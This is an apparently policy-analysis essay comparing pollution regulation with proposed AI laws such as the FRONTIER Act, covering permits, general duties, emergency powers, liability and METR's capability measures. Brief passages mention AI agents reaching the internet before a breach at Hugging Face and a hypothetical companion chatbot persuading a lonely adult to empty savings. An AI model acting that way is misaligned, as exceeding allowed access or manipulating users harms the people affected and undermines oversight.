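AI law has mostly moved faster than pollution law did in these examples, but AI also changes faster than chemistry. METR, one of the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face breach, tracks that change with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

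The latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It puts the doubling time of these horizons at about 3.6 months. If a law takes *L* months to respond and the horizon doubles every *T* months, then during the wait the horizon grows by a factor of

2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup>

For a lag of 24 months, *L*/*T* is 24/3.6, or about 6.7 doublings, and the horizon grows roughly a hundredfold. Legislators who began work when models could manage one-hour tasks would finish when models could manage hundred-hour tasks. The FRONTIER Act would also let officials wait up to two years between reviews of its thresholds. A change would then take effect at least 180 days after publication, bringing the total lag to about 30 months, in which time the horizon would grow more than 300-fold.

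The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about 131 days for models since 2023 and 197 days for the whole record. Over two years, those figures would give growth of about 48-fold and 13-fold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28 to 47 per cent when the analysis took account of humans' failed attempts.

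A larger doubt is whether tests of this kind resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about twelve minutes for its own research work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. If progress is slower in ordinary work than on tests, legislators have more time than the hundredfold figure suggests.

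The calculation shows how far one kind of ability could advance while a law is being written. It is most relevant to dangers that depend on long, skilled work, such as a complex cyberattack. Task length does not measure harm, and a hundredfold increase in it would not mean a hundred times more victims. A model can make a fake nude in seconds, and the victim suffers just as much whether or not the model can also handle a week of programming.

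Some parts of a statute go out of date faster than others. A ban on theft applies whether the theft takes an hour or a month. But a computing threshold loses its meaning as methods improve, and a product definition can fail as soon as someone sells the same thing in another form. A legislature could therefore name the harms in the statute and let officials revise the technical parts.

### Fast responses

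A law written in general terms sometimes covers a new harm without amendment. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls that faked President Biden's voice. Eighteen days later the Federal Communications Commission, which had already been studying the question, announced that a 1991 law on calls using an "artificial" voice applied to voices cloned with AI. Similarly, Techdirt reports that police have arrested a number of people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, which was a crime long before image generators existed.

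A broad definition works best when the regulator wants to act. In 1999 campaigners asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, arguing that the Clean Air Act's broad definition of "air pollutant" already covered them. The agency refused, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the definition did cover them. It took more than seven years to settle what the Act's existing wording meant.

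States have the best record of passing new laws quickly. Virginia took nineteen months to pass a law on deepfakes, and California strengthened its companion chatbot law within a year of enacting it. But laws passed in haste can be open to legal challenge. Minnesota recently banned "nudification" technology, and xAI, the developer of Grok, sued in July 2026 to block the ban. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt, has no sympathy for the apps but thinks the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. If a court agrees, Minnesota will have to pass a new law.

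Congress can draft quickly too. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act turned their June discussion draft into a bill in about seven weeks and cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But a bill has no legal force until it is enacted, which can take years or never happen. A senator introduced a bill against malicious deepfakes in December 2018, a year after the first wave, but Congress never passed it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act came more than six years after that bill was introduced.

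## Did integrated permits control pollution better?

Under EU rules, a large industrial plant's integrated permit must limit any substance the plant is likely to release in significant amounts, even if the law doesn't list that substance. Britain began issuing integrated permits in 1991, and the EU passed a law requiring them in 1996. American regulators tried parts of the idea on a smaller scale, at volunteer factories in New Jersey, in a study of a Virginia refinery and in a joint air and water rule for paper mills.

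### How an EU permit works

According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive (IED)* (2020), the current system covers about 52,000 plants, including power stations, refineries, steelworks and chemical factories. The largest group is big pig and poultry farms. The law applies only to the activities it lists, but it leaves open which pollutants it covers.

A company that wants to open a glassworks applies for a permit that covers releases to air, water and soil, waste, energy and material use, noise, smells, accident prevention and site clean-up after closure. The public can read the application and comment on it. The company may also have to record the condition of the soil at the start, because it must restore the soil to that condition when it leaves.

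The permitting authority can use a European reference document to judge how clean a glassworks can be. A bureau in Seville prepares one for each industry, with a working group of experts from governments, companies and environmental organisations. The group chooses the main environmental issues and collects emission figures from working plants. It then compares the techniques those plants use, taking account of cost and of any pollution they would shift between air, water and land.

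The group then identifies the best available techniques (BAT) and the range of emissions that plants using them achieve. Once the EU adopts these conclusions, the upper end of each range becomes the legal maximum. If the range for dust is 10 to 20 milligrams per cubic metre, the authority may set the glassworks' limit at 12 or 20, but not 25. The authority must set a stricter limit if the local air or water would otherwise fail an environmental standard.

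An authority can allow a looser limit, called a derogation, if the plant's location, local conditions or technical features would make the cost of compliance disproportionate to the benefit. It must record its reasons, and it may not allow significant pollution. *Ireland's Environment, An Integrated Assessment* (2020), from Ireland's EPA, explains that when new conclusions appear for an industry, the authority has to reconsider the permits of existing plants in that industry. It has four years to update them and make sure the plants comply. Inspectors visit each plant every one to three years, depending on the risk, and people affected by a plant can go to court.

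Much of the weighing of one medium against another therefore takes place in Seville, for a whole industry at once. This saves local officials a lot of work, but a technique that suits most glassworks may not suit one beside a small, clean river.

### Britain's system from 1991

Britain's integrated pollution control left more of the comparison to be made at each site. Inspectors in England and Wales started with new plants and large power stations in April 1991 and added the rest of heavy industry over about five years. The system covered roughly 2,000 industrial processes, while local councils continued to control air pollution from thousands of smaller ones.

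A company had to use the best available techniques that did not entail excessive cost. If it released pollutants to more than one medium, it also had to find the best practicable environmental option. Official guidance in the late 1990s offered a way of comparing options by arithmetic. For each substance *i*, the company estimated the concentration *C<sub>i</sub>* that its plant would add to the surrounding air, water or soil, and divided it by a benchmark *E<sub>i</sub>* that officials considered acceptable. It then added the results:

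index = Σ (*C<sub>i</sub>* / *E<sub>i</sub>*)

Suppose one design would add 10 per cent of the benchmark for sulphur dioxide in the air and 40 per cent of the benchmark for a metal in the river, giving it an index of 0.5. A second design would add 30 per cent and 5 per cent, so its index is 0.35 and it looks better. The method gives officials a common unit for air and water, but it treats a tenth of one benchmark as equal to a tenth of any other, even if one substance causes asthma and the other kills fish. Whoever sets the benchmarks still has to make the hard judgement about how to weigh unlike harms.

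British sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about two thirds during the 1990s. Much of the fall came from electricity companies switching from coal to gas, largely because gas had become cheaper for new power stations. European air limits also contributed. All the large plants eventually moved to integrated permits, leaving no similar plants under separate permits to compare them with.

A European version replaced Britain's system. *Uniform and Locally Tailored Emissions Standards* (Morag-Levine, 2024) describes EU pollution law as a compromise between British and German traditions. British officials wanted controls to vary with local conditions and expected proof of harm before imposing them. German officials wanted all similar plants to use the best technology, wherever they were.

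### The EU directives of 1996 and 2010

The 1996 directive on integrated pollution prevention and control required permits based on the best available techniques, but the reference documents describing those techniques were only advisory. This was the nearest Europe came to testing integrated permits without strict common limits. The European Commission found that national authorities often departed from the documents without properly considering local conditions, and that many permits set limits that were too lax. However, the officials who reported these poor results were making the case for a new law.

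The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 merged the 1996 law with six others and made the emission ranges binding. In 2020 the Commission judged the new directive effective overall. The estimated damage from these industries' air pollution had more than halved over about a decade, to just under €100 billion in 2017, while industrial output grew. Damage increased in only two sectors, waste incineration and intensive pig and poultry farming.

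Large power stations and similar combustion plants accounted for most of the improvement. The Commission attributes their lower emissions mainly to numerical limits that took effect in 2008 under an older directive, which dealt only with air. The best-documented success in the official evaluation therefore came largely from a single-medium law.

A comparison within the permits also suggests that binding limits mattered more than integration. The same permit covers air emissions, for which the ranges are binding, and energy and raw material use, for which the conclusions are usually only a reference. The Commission found clear falls in air emissions but little evidence of any effect on resource use. Other differences could also explain this contrast, because companies already have a commercial reason to save materials and they report less about them.

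Factories discharged much less heavy metal directly into rivers and the sea, but the pollution they sent through sewage works stayed about the same for ten years. Sewage works mainly treat household waste and may not remove industrial chemicals as well as a factory could. An integrated permit can still leave some of a factory's pollution to be treated at a sewage works under a different permit.

The Commission had no comparison group of similar European plants outside the system. It compared the results with a forecast of what would have happened without the 2010 law, and could not fully separate the law's effects from those of earlier directives and other EU policies. It had no EU-wide data on whether plants obeyed their permits, so it assumed they did. Independent research was scarce, and industry or environmental groups had produced much of the literature.

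The costs are only partly known. The Commission put the administrative cost of each reference document at €5 million to €10 million. It assessed the costs and benefits of the new standards for only two sectors, large combustion plants and iron and steel, because it lacked data for the others.

### Slow documents and lenient limits

Writing the reference documents takes years. The Seville bureau works on six to eight at a time, and by June 2020 plants had implemented the conclusions of only ten. The document for large combustion plants dated from 2006. The EU adopted new conclusions in 2017 and gave plants until 2021 to comply.

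The method also works better for familiar pollutants. The working groups base their ranges on measurements from existing plants, so they struggle to set a range for a substance that few plants measure, and the Commission gives several water pollutants as examples. A local authority must still limit such a substance if the plant is likely to release a significant amount, but it has no European figure to start from. The open-ended duty therefore depends on an official noticing the substance and being able to judge it.

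Where ranges exist, authorities usually choose the most lenient figure, which in most cases is still stricter than the old permit. But if the range is 10 to 20 and nearly every authority picks 20, the lower figure has little effect.

The EU tried to change this habit with a revision that legislators adopted in 2024. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) accompanied the proposal. Authorities must now set the strictest limit that a plant can achieve with the best available techniques. The revision also covers large battery factories, metal mines and more pig and poultry farms, and it requires countries to set the maximum fine for companies' worst violations at 3 per cent or more of their EU turnover. Countries had until July 2026 to put most of it into national law, so there are no useful results yet.

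Some integrated permits are integrated mainly in name. The EU lets a country divide permitting among several authorities if they coordinate their conditions. In Germany, a factory that discharges into a river still needs a separate water permit. Coordination may work well, but it depends on officials consulting one another, and the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution found that British officials failed to do this in the 1970s.

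The law also bars permits from limiting greenhouse gas emissions covered by the EU's carbon market, although plants under the directive produce about 40 per cent of the EU's greenhouse gases. As a result, the working groups have paid little attention to these gases, even at plants outside the carbon market.

### New Jersey's volunteers

New Jersey tested integrated permits without tightening pollution limits. A 1991 state law ordered a pilot, which the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *The Facility-Wide Permit Pilot Program* (2007) describes. The department approached 70 factories, of which 26 volunteered. It selected 15 of these to join three that had signed up earlier. Two withdrew, and the other 16 received permits between December 1994 and January 2006. The law allowed the department to demand tighter limits, but the department chose not to because it wanted companies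 to join and to be frank about their plants.

Each factory had to record how much of each hazardous substance it used in each production process, how much left in its products and how much escaped. One factory had a permit to release 2,000 pounds a year of trichloroethylene, a toxic solvent, from a machine that degreased metal. Its records showed releases of 94,000 pounds, and the factory eventually removed the machine.

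Another factory used carbon filters to catch solvent vapours before they reached the air. It cleaned the filters with steam, which carried the solvents into the sewer. The factory's wastewater contained up to 100,000 micrograms of solvents per litre, but the water reaching the public treatment works contained less than two. Most of the solvents had evaporated through an open drain on the way. An air inspector checking the filters or a water inspector sampling at the treatment works would have found nothing wrong. The factory solved the problem by installing different air pollution controls.

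The department promised not to fine companies for problems they disclosed voluntarily while preparing their permits. Without that promise, a manager who found 92,000 pounds of unpermitted solvent would have had a good reason not to report it.

The effect on total pollution is much harder to judge, because the change in permitted amounts is a poor measure of the change in pollution. At a polypropylene factory owned by Huntsman, the new permit raised the legal maximum for volatile organic compounds, which include many solvents, from 22.7 to 147.2 tons a year. But the factory's recorded emissions had been 224.1 tons, so the new limit was a third below what it had been releasing. The figures for several other factories show similar mismatches.

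The department also lists real reductions, such as a chemical company's decision to stop using 109,000 pounds of zinc chloride a year. But the factories had volunteered, and the department did not compare them with similar factories that kept separate permits, so some of the improvements might have happened anyway.

The permits took from one to ten years to write. Staff left, the accounts took a lot of work, and officials kept finding problems for which the state had no policy. The department does not report a total cost. It concedes that a quick reader might mistake the result for "one big air permit", because air rules were so much more detailed than water rules.

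The pilot ended in 2006 for largely administrative reasons. A new federal programme required its own kind of air permit, and the format of the state's new computer system did not fit integrated permits. Once the permits were converted, their air and water parts could no longer share an expiry date, and the department handed them back to its separate offices. Federal officials also objected to letting the factories make many changes without public notice. The 1991 law required new legislation to expand the pilot, according to FindLaw's *New Jersey Statutes Title 13*.

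The department concluded that preparing the permits had been more valuable than the permits themselves. It recommended that its separate air, water and waste programmes use the same accounts. Its experience is good evidence that examining a whole plant can uncover hidden pollution, but it does not show that the plant then needs a single permit.

### The Yorktown refinery

In late 1989 the oil company Amoco and the EPA began a joint study of Amoco's refinery at Yorktown, Virginia. According to Amoco and EPA's *Amoco/USEPA Pollution Prevention Project* (1991), the study lasted two years and cost $2.3 million, of which Amoco paid 70 per cent. Sampling alone took about a year and cost $1 million.

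The refinery generated about 27,500 tons of pollutants a year. It recovered, treated or recycled 12,000 tons on site and released the other 15,500, about 90 per cent of them to the air. Two of the largest sources surprised its managers. Chimneys that vented gases from the refining equipment released 5,200 tons of hydrocarbons a year, and loading fuel onto barges released another 784. No rule had required the company to measure either.

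Meanwhile, a new federal rule required refineries to control benzene evaporating from their wastewater. The study's data indicated that wastewater was a small source of benzene at Yorktown, although Amoco and the EPA disagreed about some of the measurements.

The study then compared two ways of cutting the refinery's hydrocarbon emissions. Existing and expected rules would remove 7,300 tons a year at an average of $2,400 a ton, or about $17.5 million. If the refinery could choose which sources to control, it could remove 97 per cent as much (7,100 tons) for about a quarter of the cost ($4.3 million, or about $600 a ton).

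This is the most striking number in the American case for integration, but nobody has shown that the savings would occur in practice. *Amoco-US EPA Pollution Prevention Project, Yorktown, Virginia* (1992) explains that the results came from simulations of proposed projects. The refinery was also in an area that met federal air standards, so it had installed few hydrocarbon controls and could still make cheap improvements. A refinery in Los Angeles would probably have had fewer cheap improvements left to make.

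Both plans counted hydrocarbons released to the air, and the cheaper one mainly controlled different sources of them, so the saving did not depend on trading air pollution against water pollution. An air regulator could offer the same flexibility without a permit covering air, water and waste, by setting one limit for all the refinery's hydrocarbon emissions. Somebody would first have to survey the whole plant and measure every source.

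The study did not cover accidents. Amoco and EPA accepted that accidents could be catastrophic, but preventing them required different skills and analysis from controlling everyday releases. The best plan for the refinery's routine emissions might therefore do nothing to prevent an explosion.

The plan did not become a model for regulation. The EPA had no policy of setting a single target for a plant and letting the company decide how to meet it, and may not have had the legal power to do so. It also lacked the technical skills to check whether such a plan achieved as much as the separate laws required. Companies had little reason to pay for similar surveys if they could not act on the results.

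### Joint rules for paper mills

In 1998 the EPA issued what it called its first integrated regulation, a set of air and water standards for pulp and paper mills. Many mills whitened their pulp with chlorine, which produced chloroform and small amounts of highly toxic dioxin. Switching to chlorine dioxide would reduce both. The agency hoped that writing the standards together would let mills plan one set of changes instead of installing equipment for an air rule and replacing it a few years later for a water rule.

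The joint rule came about in large part because two deadlines happened to coincide. Morgan, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2014), in *Ex ante and ex post cost estimates of the Cluster Rule*, explain that a 1988 settlement with environmental groups required the agency to deal with dioxin in water, while Congress separately told it in 1990 to regulate the industry's toxic air pollution. The final rule came ten years after the settlement. The air standards applied to 155 mills, 96 of which also had to meet the water standards, but the mills did not receive combined permits for air and water.

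*Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2015) compares pulp mills that the rule covered with pulp mills that it did not, before and after it took effect, using data on about 150 mills from 1991 to 2009. The table gives the paper's estimates for mills under both the air and the water standards. The two ends of each range come from different statistical methods.

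| Pollutant | Reduction the EPA predicted | Reduction relative to mills outside the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chloroform | 99% | 99% to air, 96% to water |
| Toxic air pollutants | 59% | 17–30% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 49% | 36–58% |
| Fine and coarse particles | 37% | No significant change |

This is much better evidence than the permit evaluations, because general changes in the paper market should have affected both groups of mills. But the comparison is between a joint rule and no new rule. To measure the benefit of joining the standards, researchers would need a group of mills that faced equally strict air and water limits under two separate rules. Gray and Shadbegian say that, without such a group, nobody can tell how much money the joint approach saved, if any.

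The mills had also started to improve before the rule existed. State limits and public alarm helped reduce their dioxin discharges from 70 grams a year in 1992 to 15 in 1995. The EPA expected its rule to remove another 11 grams. Gray and Shadbegian suggest that the rule's direct effect may have been mostly to make the slowest mills catch up.

The EPA forecast that the rule would impose capital costs of about $1.5 billion, which Morgan and colleagues estimate was 30 to 100 per cent too high. They suggest several reasons, including cleaner technology, flexible ways to comply, and mill closures, but cannot say how much each contributed. The agency also expected the joint standards to add 8,700 tonnes of carbon monoxide a year, though a companion rule on the mills' furnaces would more than offset this. Officials who consider air and water together may still decide to accept more of one pollutant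 in order to reduce another.

A proper test of integration would compare similar plants with the same limits, some with a single permit and others with separate permits. None of these programmes included such a test. The evidence that strict, binding limits reduce pollution is therefore much stronger than the evidence that combining them in one permit does.

### One safety review for an AI developer

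The AI equivalent of an integrated permit would be a single safety review of all the serious harms that a model or its developer could cause. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on catastrophic risk, proposes something similar in form. Under the bill, a new official in the Commerce Department would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to examine AI developers.

Only "very large" developers would have to hire such an organisation, according to Rep. Trahan's office. These are companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years. The organisation would continually assess the company's safety framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, and could demand unredacted records at any time. This is much closer contact than a factory has with an inspector who visits every year or two. If the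 organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The companies would choose and pay their own reviewers. With only a handful of possible clients, a reviewer would have a strong financial reason not to upset any of them. The bill requires licences, prohibits serious misstatements and has Congress's audit office report each year on whether the reviewers are independent of the industry. The European permits avoid this conflict of interest because public authorities grant them, though a company can still lobby those authorities.

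The biggest difference from an integrated permit is that the review would cover only catastrophic risk. A company would pass if its safeguards ensured that a model's expected benefits of every kind outweighed that risk alone. Suppose a reviewer could put a model's benefits at 100 units, its catastrophic risk at 30 and all its other harms, such as fraud and bad medical advice, at 90. The model would pass even though its total harm of 120 is greater than its benefits.

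A narrow review may also miss the side effects of safeguards. For example, a developer might store every conversation for five years and let its staff search them to catch people seeking help with a biological weapon. This would reduce the risk of an attack, but a thief or a dishonest employee could gain access to millions of private conversations. In a narrow review, a verification organisation would assess the risk of an attack and could ignore the risk to privacy. An integrated review would require the same people to consider both risks and ask whether a shorter storage period would work almost as well.

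That is the best argument for copying the permits. But the Yorktown study illustrates an advantage of narrow review. Preventing catastrophes takes different skills from controlling everyday harm, and reviewers who spent most of their time on thousands of complaints about bad advice might neglect a rare and much worse danger. A single review would probably need separate specialist teams and someone to check how each team's demands affected the others.

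### Harms that nobody can meter

Regulators can measure what leaves a factory, though not easily. Even a small refinery may have more than 10,000 valves, seals and other possible leak points, and the hydrocarbons that escaped at the Yorktown refinery equalled only 0.3 per cent of its crude oil. Still, engineers could list the equipment, sample the main sources and estimate the rest. In New Jersey, records of what factories bought and used helped reveal releases that had been left out of their permits.

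No one can draw up a similar account for a general-purpose model. Its possible uses have no complete list, and harms do not have to add up to a known total. Testers can only try a sample of tasks. If a model fails dangerously in a share *p* of its uses, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tests will find no failure is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses and a reviewer runs 10,000 tests. The reviewer has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If people then use the model 100 million times a day, it will fail dangerously about 1,000 times a day. This calculation also optimistically assumes that the tests resemble real use. Once customers connect the model to equipment or data the reviewer never considered, even a million clean tests may be weak evidence about the new use.

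An AI permit therefore could not guarantee that a developer had dealt with every harm. But like the EU's open-ended duty, it could require limits or safeguards for any serious harm the developer has reason to expect, listed or not. The European reference documents would be harder to copy because they depend on years of measurements from similar plants, and plants then get another four years to comply. METR's latest estimate is that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 13 times in four years.

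Reviewing an AI model before every change would also be too slow if each review took as long as New Jersey's permits. The state's factories could alter their equipment without prior approval if their releases stayed under a cap and did not rise per unit of product. An AI developer might similarly update a model without prior review as long as its results on an agreed set of safety tests did not get worse. This would work only for harms that the tests measure, so the developer would still have to watch for others after release.

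New Jersey's accounts may be the easiest part to adapt. Each developer could keep a record of where it uses its models, which large customers build on them, and each customer's purpose and model version. The record could never be complete, especially for models that anyone can download. But if an update made a model misread dates, officials who received complaints about a bank, a clinic and a benefits office could check whether all three used the same version.

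## Would general duties and emergency powers cover harms that no law lists?

A law can cover unlisted harms without requiring permits. It can impose a general duty on companies to control serious hazards, including those no rule lists. It can give officials emergency power to stop dangerous activities. Or it can leave victims to claim damages for negligence or a defective product. American and British courts have decades of experience with all three, mostly from factories and workplaces.

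### Recognised hazards at work

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 works mainly through specific standards, such as the height of a guardrail. For everything else it has a general duty clause, which tells employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce the clause, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must prove four things:

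1. A condition or activity at the workplace was a hazard to employees.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm.
4. The employer had a feasible way to remove the hazard or greatly reduce it.

The general duty clause can cover dangers that no rule mentions. OSHA has no standard for working with killer whales, but it cited SeaWorld after a whale killed a trainer in Florida in 2010. A federal appeals court upheld the citation in 2014. The court treated SeaWorld's own precautions with that whale as part of the evidence that the company had recognised the danger.

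Newer hazards are harder to prove. In the 1990s OSHA cited Megawest Financial, which managed apartments, for failing to protect its staff from violent tenants. A judge at the commission that hears employers' appeals cancelled the citation in 1995 because OSHA had not proved that Megawest or its industry recognised such violence as a hazard of the job. In 2019 the commission upheld a similar citation against Integra Health Management, issued after a client stabbed one of its workers to death on a home visit. By then OSHA had published guidance on violence against health and social workers, and Integra's training discussed the danger.

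Even a familiar hazard can be hard to prove without a specific rule. In another 2019 case, the commission cancelled a citation over an Ohio roofer's death from heatstroke because OSHA had not shown that the heat that day was a hazard or that its proposed remedies would have worked. California has had a specific heat standard since 2005. Public Citizen, a consumer group, calculated that between 2013 and 2017 California carried out about 50 times as many inspections that found heat violations as OSHA did nationwide under the general duty clause. That comparison supports the case for harm-specific laws. OSHA's fines are also small. In 2025 the maximum was $16,550 for a serious violation and ten times that for a wilful or repeated one.

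### A duty to look for chemical hazards

A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Six years later Congress amended the Clean Air Act to include a general duty on accidental releases. Companies that handle extremely hazardous substances must identify what could go wrong, design and maintain a safe plant, and limit the damage if a release happens. Larger users of 140 chemicals listed by the EPA must also file a risk plan, but the general duty covers extremely hazardous substances in any quantity, whether or not they are listed.

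A duty to identify hazards suits emergent risks better than a duty to control recognised ones, because a company can breach it by failing to look for hazards. However, Congress said that the duty applies "in the same manner and to the same extent" as the workplace clause, so a company can argue that the duty, like that clause, covers only recognised hazards.

The duty also depends on someone enforcing it before an accident. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, set off an explosion of ammonium nitrate, which was not on the EPA's list, killing 15 people. In 2006 the agency had fined the company $2,300 over its risk plan for ammonia, which was listed. The general duty arguably allowed officials to ask about the ammonium nitrate too, but they used the list to decide what to check.

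### The British general duty

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes the general duty central instead of a supplement to detailed standards. Employers must ensure the health and safety of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and must protect members of the public whom their business may affect. Once prosecutors show that the business exposed people to a risk, the employer has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable.

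This makes prosecution much easier than in the United States. In 2008 the House of Lords upheld convictions over the death of a man buried under the load of soil from his dumper truck. Nobody knew exactly how the accident had happened, and the judges held that prosecutors did not have to explain it. The Health and Safety Executive completed 248 prosecutions in 2023/24 and won convictions in 92 per cent. Deaths from injuries at work fell from 651 in 1974 to 138 in 2023/24, although Britain also lost much of its mining and heavy industry in those years.

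The British duty does not cover every unforeseen danger either. In a 2011 case about a worker crushed by a sweet-making machine, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction but said foreseeability matters in deciding whether a risk existed. An employer need not have foreseen the exact accident, but a danger nobody could have foreseen would probably fall outside the Act.

### A general duty for AI developers

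Suppose Congress gave AI developers a duty worded like the American workplace clause but protecting the public. After the supervised blackout, a prosecutor could describe the hazard broadly, as the failure of software that several electricity companies share. Engineers have recognised that hazard for years, but the commission that hears OSHA appeals expects the agency to define a hazard precisely enough for an employer to know what to control. The prosecutor could instead describe it precisely, as this model's mistakes under an unusual combination of heat and demand, but nobody had recognised that hazard before the blackout.

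The developer could be liable for the second blackout, because by then it would know about the flaw. A duty limited to recognised hazards therefore covers an emergent risk only after the first accident. That is faster than waiting for new legislation, but it does not help the first victims.

A recognition test may also discourage companies from looking for hazards. SeaWorld's precautions helped to prove the case against it, and a developer's test results could do the same. To prevent this, a legislature could also require developers to investigate, as the chemical duty does. A company that ran no sensible tests would then break the law even if it did not know what they would have found. A court could judge a company's tests against those of other developers. But the company would still have a good defence if reasonable tests would have missed the flaw.

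The kinds of harm that the duty covers also matter. An OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have struggled to argue that nobody had recognised the danger. But a duty limited to death and physical injury would not have covered the breach. U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* would give AI chatbot developers a duty of care. Depending on how the final text defined harm, that duty might cover a companion chatbot that persuaded a lonely adult to empty a savings account. It would not cover the model that advised the electricity companies unless that model counted as a chatbot.

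### Emergency powers in pollution law

American waste law lets the EPA sue or issue an order when waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment, even if the waste is not on the agency's hazardous list and the company has broken no other rule. The Clean Air Act gives the agency a similar power over pollution sources. Under that act, the EPA normally has to go to court, but if a lawsuit would take too long, it can issue an order lasting up to 60 days.

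The EPA has rarely used its emergency power over air pollution. In November 1971, dangerous levels of soot built up over Birmingham, Alabama, and in the middle of the night the agency got a court order that made 23 companies cut back or shut down. In May 2021, it ordered the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands to stop work for 60 days after the refinery sprayed oil droplets over nearby homes and into the tanks where residents collected drinking water.

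The limits of the power are clearer in cases where harm develops slowly. In February 2023 the government sued Denka, a company that made synthetic rubber in Louisiana, over chloroprene, which the EPA considers a likely cause of cancer. The case did not depend on Denka having broken its permit. Denka replied that there was no emergency. No court settled the question, because the next administration dropped the case in March 2025.

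In a 1996 case about private lawsuits under the waste law, the Supreme Court held that a danger is "imminent" only if it exists when the lawsuit begins, though the harm may come later. The fast-food company KFC Western had cleaned up oil-contaminated soil on land it owned in Los Angeles and then sued the previous owners for the cost. It lost because it had already removed the soil.

An AI law modelled on these powers could cover an unlisted harm, because officials would only have to show that a model was dangerous. But they could not use it against a danger that nobody had noticed. On the morning of the blackout, officials could not have acted on the flaw in the electricity companies' model, though by that evening they could have ordered every other electricity company to stop using the model.

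### Negligence, defective products and bankruptcy

To win a negligence claim, a victim normally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A product liability claim focuses on whether the product was defective. Neither claim requires a statute about the particular injury, so both could cover harms that no AI law lists.

Courts have begun to apply product liability to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy to proceed against Character.AI. She treated the company's chatbot app as a product where the complaint concerned its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which left open whether the design was defective.

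Unforeseen harm is a problem here too. For years an English tannery spilled solvent on its floor, and the solvent seeped through the ground to a drinking-water borehole more than a mile away. The House of Lords decided in *Cambridge Water* (1993) that the tannery owed the water company nothing, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen such damage when the spills happened. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and does not require victims to prove negligence, but it generally excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

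Damages can also be too large to collect. If a harm of size *H* has a probability *p*, and the company has assets *A*, then the most it can expect to pay is

*p* × min(*H*, *A*)

Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer has $50 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer can expect to pay only $5 million on average. A safeguard costing $20 million would therefore be well worth it for society but lose the company money. A high stock market value would do little to cover the damage, because it could vanish on the day of the disaster.

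Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust set up to compensate its victims has in recent years paid about 5 per cent of the value of each claim. Compulsory insurance is one remedy for such shortfalls. American nuclear plants must buy cover and contribute to a shared pool, which together provide about $16 billion after an accident. But insurers base their prices largely on past claims, and there are none for an emergent risk.

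Even so, liability may make other rules more effective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms as the backstop of a federal framework and would not give companies blanket protection for following the rules. It also calls liability the hardest part of the framework to define. A policy outline, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), argues that common safety standards would help courts decide who is liable. It warns that legal protections written for makers of military equipment can shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have anticipated.

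### Emergency and corrective orders in Congress

In November 2026 members of Congress put forward two proposals that would let officials step in before a disaster. The first was Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. The July version already included an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

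The U.S. House of Representatives text defines that as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Like the Supreme Court's reading of the waste law, this arguably allows action when the risk exists now and the harm would come later. But the risk must still meet the bill's definition of catastrophic, which requires weapons, certain unsupervised acts or loss of control. The supervised blackout would therefore not allow the Secretary to suspend the electricity companies' model, even if a second blackout seemed likely.

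Trahan's revisions include a power to issue corrective orders requiring a developer to fix a problem. She announced them on 19 November with a section-by-section summary and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service). What triggers an order will depend on the final wording. The July bill already required the private organisations that review the largest developers to have a procedure for prescribing corrective action, but only where a company was not keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. If the new orders use the same test, an unlisted harm will not qualify.

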